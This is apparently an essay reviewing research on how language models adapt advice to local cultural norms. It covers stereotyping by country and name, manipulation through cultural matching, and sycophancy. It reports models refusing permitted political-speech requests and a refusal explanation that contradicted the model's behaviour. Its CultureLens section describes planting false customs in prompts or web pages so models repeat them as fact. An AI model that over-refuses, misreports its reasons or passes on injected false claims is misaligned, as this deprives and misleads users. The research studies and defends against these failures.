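The prompt stated the norm, so the model didn't need to know it already. The model had to answer either that the norm should take priority or that the preference was acceptable. Calling a preference acceptable is a weaker claim than saying a norm should take priority, so the wording should have favoured the preference.

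The table below shows how often each model chose the preference. The last two columns come from a different version, in which the models answered the same survey as people did. The survey asked what they would personally do and what most people would consider appropriate.

| Model | Wikipedia-derived items | NormAd items | Survey: own choice | Survey: appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 45% | 24% | 10% |
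| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3% | 21% | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24% | 2% | 39% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 1% | 43% | 9% |

Borah and colleagues say that Llama and GPT-5.4-mini favour preferences, and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral favour norms. But even Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the norm in most cases on the main test. GPT-5.4-mini's exact rate is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure for both sources and about 36% in another table.

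The models ranked differently in the survey version. Mistral almost never allowed the preference in the main test but chose it 43% of the time when asked what it would do. OLMo moved from the middle of the NormAd ranking to the top, while Llama and GPT-5.4-mini became stricter. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the survey version used only 63 scenarios and didn't label the local norm. Still, a developer couldn't use the main test alone to predict which of these models would give a user more freedom.

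Some results suggest that models apply norms mechanically. When both people wanted to depart from a custom, Llama allowed it in 75% of NormAd scenarios, about twice as often as when only one did. Larger versions of the five open-weight models allowed it in only 26% of such cases on average. In the rest, they told two people to follow a custom neither wanted. This might be good advice if other guests were watching, but it would be odd for two friends alone.

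The strength of the person's reason made almost no difference to whether their preference prevailed. Averaged over the models, preferences about minor convenience prevailed in 24.4% of cases, while those about matters such as health, safety or privacy prevailed in 23.5%. Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, so some are probably in the wrong group. But an adviser who cared about how much a norm burdens people should have produced a much larger difference.

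### Instruction tuning in different directions

Borah and colleagues also compared the five open-weight models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more so. It moved Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo towards the norm, with the largest shift in Mistral.

Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads a model to favour the user's wishes, while training for respectful behaviour leads it to favour norms. Llama's documentation describes training on human preferences for helpfulness and safety. But OLMo's developers also trained it on preferred and rejected answers, and it changed in the opposite direction. The documentation is too general to show what caused either change, and Borah and colleagues present the link only as a correlation.

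The base versions may also be an unreliable starting point, since even after tuning, some models were sensitive to the order of the options. When judging what was appropriate, OLMo chose the norm 65% of the time if it was option A and 98% if it was option B. Randomizing the order prevents this from favouring either side overall, but answers that depend so much on the letter aren't based very closely on the situation.

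### People disagree most about home

The human study involved 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged seven of the 63 scenarios, some set in their own country and others in nearby or distant ones. "Agreement" in the table is the share of participants who chose the more common answer.

| Setting | Would follow the norm | Judged the norm appropriate | Agreement |
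|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66% | 69% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 75% | 78% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79% | 74% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country. Group size could explain part of this, because small groups tend to make agreement look higher than it is. If the true split were 70 to 30, average agreement would be about 79% in groups of three and 75% in groups of five. The comparison is therefore fair only if the groups were about the same size in all three settings. The first column doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that people were most willing to depart from a norm in their own country.

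In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. Of the Brazilians who judged it, 80% thought accepting was appropriate, but only 20% would have accepted. The group was probably tiny, so the percentages mean little by themselves. Still, a person can know a norm well and know that breaking it does no harm. Foreigners may be more cautious because they can't tell which customs are flexible.

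Models didn't reproduce this uncertainty. Borah and colleagues had each model answer every scenario as people of various countries, ages and genders, and measured how often its answers agreed. They checked whether the models' answers varied most where people's did. The best correlation across scenarios was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Even a perfect model would have scored below 1, because small groups give a noisy measure of human disagreement. But the models were also too uniform, giving the same answer about what was appropriate in 96% of repeated runs on average.

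A model could match the majority view in a place and still mislead a user. If just over half the people in a city think guests should wait to be served, the model can safely advise a user to wait, but it would be wrong to say that everyone there expects it.

### Respect or stereotype?

In the main test, the models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more often in South Asian, East and Southeast Asian, and Middle Eastern ones. They allowed between 3% and 35% of preferences, depending on the country. Llama allowed preferences most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

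Following local norms could be a form of respect. Psychologists distinguish "tight" societies, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviation, from "loose" ones. If people in Pakistan react more strongly to a breach than people in Australia, advice that ignored this would expose users there to trouble. The scenarios also differ by country. The Saudi ones may contain more norms like those about religious dress, which are more serious than norms about tipping.

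Other evidence suggests that stereotypes also play a part. Participants from India chose the preference for themselves as often as those from the United Kingdom (24%) and about as often as those from the United States (23%). They were a little stricter about what was appropriate, at 19% compared with 22% and 27%. The participants came from an online panel and judged situations in several countries, so their answers can't establish how strict India is. But they don't support treating an Indian user as someone with much less interest in making their own choices.

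The models' treatment of visitors is harder to defend. They allowed preferences least often when the actor and receiver came from the same country, and more often when the actor was a foreigner. People also excuse outsiders who don't know the rules, but participants in the human study claimed the most freedom at home. A model that makes exceptions for tourists while holding residents to every custom reverses this pattern and gives the least freedom to the people who live with the norm all the time.

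In some explanations, the models openly relied on a person's identity. In one scenario set in Iran, where people prefer to offer things with the right hand or both hands, a model told an older man to follow the custom but let a younger man use his left hand. One reason it gave was that the first man was an "older Iranian male." Such cases weren't typical, since age and gender changed the results by only about a percentage point across all the models.

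Researchers could distinguish respect for local norms from stereotyping by changing only the country's name and keeping the norm, the user's preference and the likely reaction the same. If the model still gave the person in Lahore less freedom than the person in Sydney, the difference would come from its assumptions about Pakistan. Until someone runs that test, it's safer for a model to tell both users what people expect and what might happen if they break the norm, and let them decide. A model's judgment of how strict a country is deserves little trust, because models estimated differences between societies poorly in the survey.

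### What OpenAI allows localization to change

Two large developers have published relevant policies. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's approach to localization, which means adapting its products to a country. OpenAI wants its systems to use local languages, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. When it published the policy in February 2026, it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated local curricula and teaching approaches.

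In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, the policy doesn't let localization override the binding rules in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of these rules is to take an objective point of view. A localized version may change the wording of its answers, but not the facts or the balance between them. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected response must state what kind of information is missing and why.

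OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how firmly the different rules apply. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which mostly concern safety. They can override defaults such as objectivity and truthfulness, but only with an explicit instruction. For guidelines on matters such as tone, hints in the conversation can be enough. A model could therefore become more formal because a user writes in Korean, but it shouldn't change its account of the facts for that reason.

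On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The limit on localization very probably remains. OpenAI had presented it in February alongside its "red-line principles", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found those principles unchanged. The objectivity default also remains, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear.

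The revision also made following relevant social norms a default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, so a user should usually be able to tell the model to disregard local custom.

These rules fit the distinction between describing and advising fairly well. A model should give every user the same facts about Afghan or Indonesian norms, but its advice can take the relevant norms into account. It is hard to decide which norms are relevant. An Indonesian in Toronto who asks about a dinner in Osaka has a connection to three countries, and may care most about the one host they know. A national version of a chatbot complicates the decision further, because the government that helps to shape it may have its own view of which customs are normal.

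### Anthropic's open question

In Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. They add that pluralism doesn't mean pleasing everyone or never taking a position. This guidance favours adapting to the person but leaves Claude to judge when a local norm deserves support.

The constitution also doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages. Anthropic acknowledged this in July 2026, after finding that they do vary. The company wrote that it hadn't deliberately chosen this variation and wasn't yet sure how much was desirable. Some of it might suit the conversational norms of each language, and some might mean Claude follows Anthropic's intentions more closely in some languages than in others.

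Anthropic proposes learning what speakers of each language want and weighing their views. That would still leave decisions to make, since Hindi speakers will disagree among themselves, as people in PACT did about their own countries. But if most Hindi speakers wanted their business plans criticized as frankly as Russian speakers' plans tend to be, Claude's extra warmth in Hindi would be a fault to correct in training.

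## When does adapting to local norms become manipulation?

Claude's extra warmth in Hindi could lead someone to invest in a weak business plan. Whether that would be manipulation depends on how the warmth influences them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat manipulation as influence that works by staying hidden or bypassing a person's judgment. Someone who tells a visitor that Indonesian hosts set presents aside influences the visitor openly, and the visitor can ask why. A salesman who copies a customer's accent to seem like a neighbour relies on the customer not noticing.

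A model can manipulate its user by adapting to local norms in ways the user can't see. Other people can also manipulate the model by feeding it false claims about a place, which it may then pass on as local custom.

### Guessing a culture from a name

Users can't object to an adaptation they don't know about, and some never asked for one. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a first name is enough to change a model's answers. Four open-weight models answered questions about food and drink, clothing, and traditions, both with no name in the prompt and with prompts that began "My name is". The study used 30 popular names from each of 30 countries. Another model judged whether each answer favoured the name's country, and it agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 300.

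On average, the share of answers that favoured the name's country rose modestly, from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from about 6% to 10% for traditions. The increases were much larger for names from Japan, South Korea, India and the United States, at roughly 20 to 35 percentage points.

A name can also suggest the wrong country. When the user was called Maria, 11.5% of the answers leaned towards Mexico, 9.1% towards the United States and only 0.8% towards Portugal. Pawar and colleagues also asked models to list the countries a name might come from, and then to pick one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but picked another country. Guessing that someone called James is American is understandable, because far more people with that name live in the United States than in Canada, but the guess is wrong for every Canadian called James.

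The study didn't cover etiquette, where a wrong guess could do more harm. Suppose a chatbot has stored the name Takashi and assumes its user follows Japanese customs, although he grew up in São Paulo. He sees only the advice and has no reason to suspect that his name affected it. Such cases could be common, since OpenAI found that the user's name was the most frequent single item in ChatGPT's stored memories. Pawar and colleagues want developers to train models to be open about their assumptions.

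### Would it still work if the model disclosed it?

Rao and colleagues warn that users may see excessive adaptation as manipulative mimicry, especially if it looks like a shortcut to acceptance by a group. They also cite studies suggesting that chatbots designed for particular groups, such as Black Americans, can increase users' trust and comfort. A culturally matched reply could plausibly make people more likely to follow bad advice, but those studies don't show that it does, and the risk is poorly measured. Rao and colleagues recommend that models adapt to preferences users provide, and that users be able to opt out.

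Asking whether an adaptation would still work after the model disclosed it can separate many acceptable adaptations from manipulative ones. An adaptation that would stop working probably depends on concealment.

Adapting advice about presents to local customs is clearly not manipulative, because telling the user which country's custom the advice follows only makes it more useful. Using respectful verb endings in Korean isn't manipulative either, since any Korean reader can see them.

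The praise for the business plan does worse on this test, because the user would probably discount it if Claude added that it would have been more critical in Russian. Anthropic didn't choose this difference deliberately, so "misleading" may be a fairer word than "manipulative", but the user has the same reason to want to know about it. A sales chatbot clearly fails the test if it calls an older customer "auntie" because customers buy more from someone who sounds like family. If it explained why it chose the word, the customer would probably feel less affection and more suspicion.

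The test is too strict to apply to every polite sentence. A thank-you note would please the giver less if the writer admitted finding the vase ugly. But people know that thank-you notes are kind whatever the present, so the practice itself hides nothing. A better test is whether people would still accept the practice if they knew how it worked.

The test can also be too lenient. People may trust a familiar way of speaking even after they learn why a chatbot uses it, so the familiarity may still bypass their judgment.

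An experiment could measure both problems. Let $a_0$ be the share of people who follow a piece of advice in a neutral style, $a_1$ the share who follow it in a culturally matched style, and $a_2$ the share who follow the matched version after the model discloses the matching. If matching has an effect, the part of it that depends on concealment is

$$\frac{a_1-a_2}{a_1-a_0}$$

Suppose 50% of people followed the advice in the neutral version, 70% followed it when it was matched to their norms, and 55% followed it when a notice disclosed the matching. Concealment would then account for three quarters of the effect of matching. Any notice might make people warier, so another group should see the neutral version with a similar notice. The researchers should also include some bad advice. If matching made people follow bad advice as readily as good advice, it would be bypassing their judgment even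 when fully disclosed.

### A default also influences people

A model that never adapts to local norms still influences its users. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found this with an automatic writing assistant.

The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without help. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. When a writer in the GPT-4o group paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested a suggestion of up to ten words, which the writer could accept with one key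 or ignore by typing on.

The instructions to GPT-4o didn't mention a country, but its most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas. In a preliminary check, telling it to give American suggestions made no noticeable difference. The model switched to Indian suggestions when the text already had an Indian context, so its default mattered most at the start of a piece.

Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions they saw in each task, compared with 19% for Americans. The model wrote about 53% of the text in Indian participants' finished pieces, compared with 42% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report that the suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American style, and that some described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The suggestions also made writing within each country more alike.

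The suggestions saved Indians about 35% of their time and Americans about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indians had to work harder for this benefit, citing in part that they edited suggestions in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. That difference is weak evidence, because with only 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and a gap of 4 could easily be chance. The researchers' significance test treated 100 random resamples of each group's tasks as new observations, which makes almost any difference look significant.

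Of the four tasks, the email to a boss is the closest to etiquette. The most common suggestions for it were stock phrases such as "finds you well", which Agarwal and colleagues consider generic. The suggestions therefore leaned Western more clearly for food and festivals than for manners.

Nobody designed the suggestion "Christmas" to persuade Indian writers, so the experiment isn't an example of deliberate manipulation. But some of them might have rejected the suggestion if a label had identified it as typical of American writing, so the case for disclosure applies to defaults as much as to adaptations.

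### Giving a model a false custom

People can also influence the model. In one condition of CultureLens, the prompt named the country and added a norm that contradicted the documented one. The share of written advice that matched the documented norm was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when the prompt named only the country. It fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, all lower than when the prompt gave no information about the place.

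Llama restated the contradictory norm as fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%, and almost all of their answers presented the advice as the custom of the named country. This goes further than accepting the false statement as a premise the user had chosen, which we could defend.

Arif and colleagues wanted to know whether the models lacked the correct information or had it and didn't use it. They used attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier words as it processes later ones.

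1. They gave the model a prompt containing the country, the contradictory norm, the situation and the question.
2. They cut the attention links from everything after the user's message back to the words of the norm. The model then had to write its answer without looking back at those words.
3. They checked whether the advice matched the documented norm.
4. They compared scenarios that the model had answered correctly from the country alone with those it had answered incorrectly.

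This didn't work for Qwen, because most of its layers have no attention links that the researchers could cut. Instead, they erased the norm by replacing the model's internal record of it with the average of its records of the situation text.

| Advice that matched the documented norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the country alone, contradictory norm left in place | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
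| Correct from the country alone, norm blocked or erased | 88.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Incorrect from the country alone, contradictory norm left in place | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Incorrect from the country alone, norm blocked or erased | 13.9% | 25.8% | 22.9% |

Blocking the false statement usually restored the right answer when the model had the right information, but helped much less when it didn't. The correct information was therefore still available, but the contradictory norm had overridden it.

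Part of this result was almost guaranteed, since a model that can't access the false norm has much the same prompt as one that never received it. But a more selective test still produced 73% of the full effect in Llama, by blocking the norm in only four of 32 layers, and 86% in Gemma, by blocking it in six of 48. The models took in true norms at the same layers as false ones, and Arif and colleagues found little sign that the models checked either against what they had learned about the country.

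### The source matters more than the truth

Arif and colleagues kept the wording of a contradictory norm the same and changed only what surrounded it in the prompt. This had a large effect on how often the advice still matched the documented norm, as the table shows.

| How the prompt presented the contradictory norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
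| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen was the model most likely to resist the false norm when the prompt didn't mention a guide, and the least likely when it did. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma about 10 points less likely to resist, and made almost no difference to Qwen.

This could matter for chatbots that search the web, because the pages they retrieve come with an apparent source. Suppose a tour company publishes a guide claiming that visitors to a country must bring their hosts an expensive present, and the company sells such presents in its own shop. A chatbot could find this page and pass the claim on as local custom. The company would then be influencing the user without the user's knowledge, even though the model had no intention of misleading anyone.

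Many answers became correct again when the user expressed doubt, but a model that drops a false norm because the user sounds unsure might drop a true one for the same reason.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to follow a true norm. Without a country in the prompt, they followed true norms that departed from their default in only 61% to 67% of the scenarios from outside the Anglophone countries. Naming the country raised this to 88% to 92%. A user who explains that people set presents aside, but doesn't mention Indonesia, may therefore get advice based on the model's default. Naming the country made the models more likely to accept an unfamiliar custom, whether or not it was true.

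### Training models to resist

Arif and colleagues then tried to correct the problem with further training. They held back eight countries for testing and compared two methods. One trained the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country. The other added prompts with general values, true norms and contradictory norms. When a prompt contained a contradictory norm, the example answer corrected the false statement before giving advice. These are the results for the eight held-back countries.

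| Model | Further training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and contradictory norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 60.2% | 91.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama | Country only | 67.0% | 99.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama | With corrections | 68.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemma | None | 62.5% | 93.8% | 15.7% |
| Gemma | Country only | 70.5% | 99.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma | With corrections | 70.4% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
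| Qwen | None | 73.7% | 95.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen | Country only | 77.3% | 100.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen | With corrections | 74.4% | 88.8% | 93.4% |

Training on the country alone improved the models' advice but made them easier to mislead. Training with corrections raised the rate of matching advice to between 85% and 93% when the prompt stated a contradictory norm, across seen and unseen countries. When the prompt stated a true norm, however, the rate was 5 to 7 points lower than for the untrained models.

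The trained models did better when given a false norm than when given only the country, which is odd if they were checking the claim against what they had learned about the place. One explanation is that a false norm reveals the topic, and the right answer in CultureLens is often the opposite of that norm. A model that treats "gifts are opened immediately" as suspect only has to reverse it. Real errors often can't be corrected this way. A guide might describe a custom that only older people still follow, or exaggerate how much people mind when a custom is ignored, and reversing such a claim would produce another error.

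Arif and colleagues also found that the corrected models were less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. They warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their community. For example, a model that had learned a single national rule about presents might tell Chinese Indonesians that they were wrong about their own family's custom.

### How much should a new claim count?

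A model has to believe some of its users' claims to learn from them, but it's easy to exploit if it believes them all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to decide how much to trust a claim. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a claimed custom is false, so the odds that it's true are 1 to 4. If a guide is nine times as likely to state the custom when it's true as when it's false, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. The model should then follow the guide despite its initial doubts.

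The models' deference to guides was therefore partly reasonable. CultureLens itself takes its right answers from a guide. But every claim in this condition was false, so deferring always lowered a model's score. A fairer test would mix true and false claims in realistic proportions. A good reasoner would still resist a guide when it had strong evidence against the claim, however, and the models resisted only 5% to 8% of the time, so they can't have done this often.

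Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' rule to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. One of their three tasks used the NormAd stories. Let $X$ mean that an action is socially acceptable and $E$ that it takes place in a particular country. They asked the model for the probabilities on the right of this formula, and calculated what its answer should be once it learned the country:

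$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \text{not }X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

For example, when a story has no stated location, a model might give an 80% probability that finishing everything on the plate is acceptable. If, by the model's estimates, the story is also four times as likely to be set in Egypt when the behaviour is unacceptable as when it is acceptable, then specifying Egypt as the setting should lower the 80% to 50%.

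Atwell and colleagues then compared the model's actual estimates under three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave only the country. In the second, it added that a named person believed the action was acceptable there, and in the third, that the user believed this. Another person's opinion can be evidence, so some shift in the estimate is reasonable in the second condition. They treated any further shift in the third as sycophancy, because only the believer's identity had changed.

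All the reported models moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the other person's. The average extra shift would take a 50% estimate to about 52% for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to about 76% for the smallest Llama model. These figures combine etiquette with moral judgments and predictions about how conversations will end, so the effect on etiquette alone may differ.

Some of the extra weight could be justified when the subject is local custom. A user from Cairo is a more reliable source on Egyptian table manners than an unknown person called Emma. The prompts didn't identify the user as a local, so the models had no specific reason to assume this, but users often ask about places they know. A test of sycophancy on norms should vary where both people come from.

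Bayes' rule also tests only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and a model with perfectly consistent estimates could still be wrong about Egypt. Even when the prompt contained no one's opinion, the models' estimates typically differed from the ones calculated with Bayes' rule by 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because it's hard to give a sensible probability that a dinner took place in Egypt given that someone's behaviour was acceptable.

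### Who may speak for a place?

A model that weighs sources also has to distinguish people who report a norm from authorities who impose a rule. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested this on political speech in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it asked ten models, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five places that don't.

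Refusal rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause. Laws don't explain every result, because refusals were also common for Taiwan, which the Board counts as permissive. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story on the study published by ABC News, describes how a model might refuse a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants material about events in China, even though Chinese law doesn't apply there.

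In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the king of Thailand and mentioned the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. A model should warn someone in Bangkok of the legal risk, but the laws don't show what Thai people consider appropriate. A government may enforce such a law because many people would otherwise break it. If a model treats the law as a shared norm, it presents the government's position as the view of everyone who lives there.

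The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government pressure affects an answer, and to name the restriction and the country. Companies can't rely on the models' explanations for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, its explanation was that the rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Disclosure protects users only if it's true, so developers need to check a model's explanations against its behaviour.

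Governments can also make claims about manners. If a government wrote in its travel guide that people in the country find criticism of their leaders rude, the models in CultureLens would probably repeat this as local custom. A better answer would attribute the claim to the government, mention any legal risk separately, and add any survey findings on residents' views.
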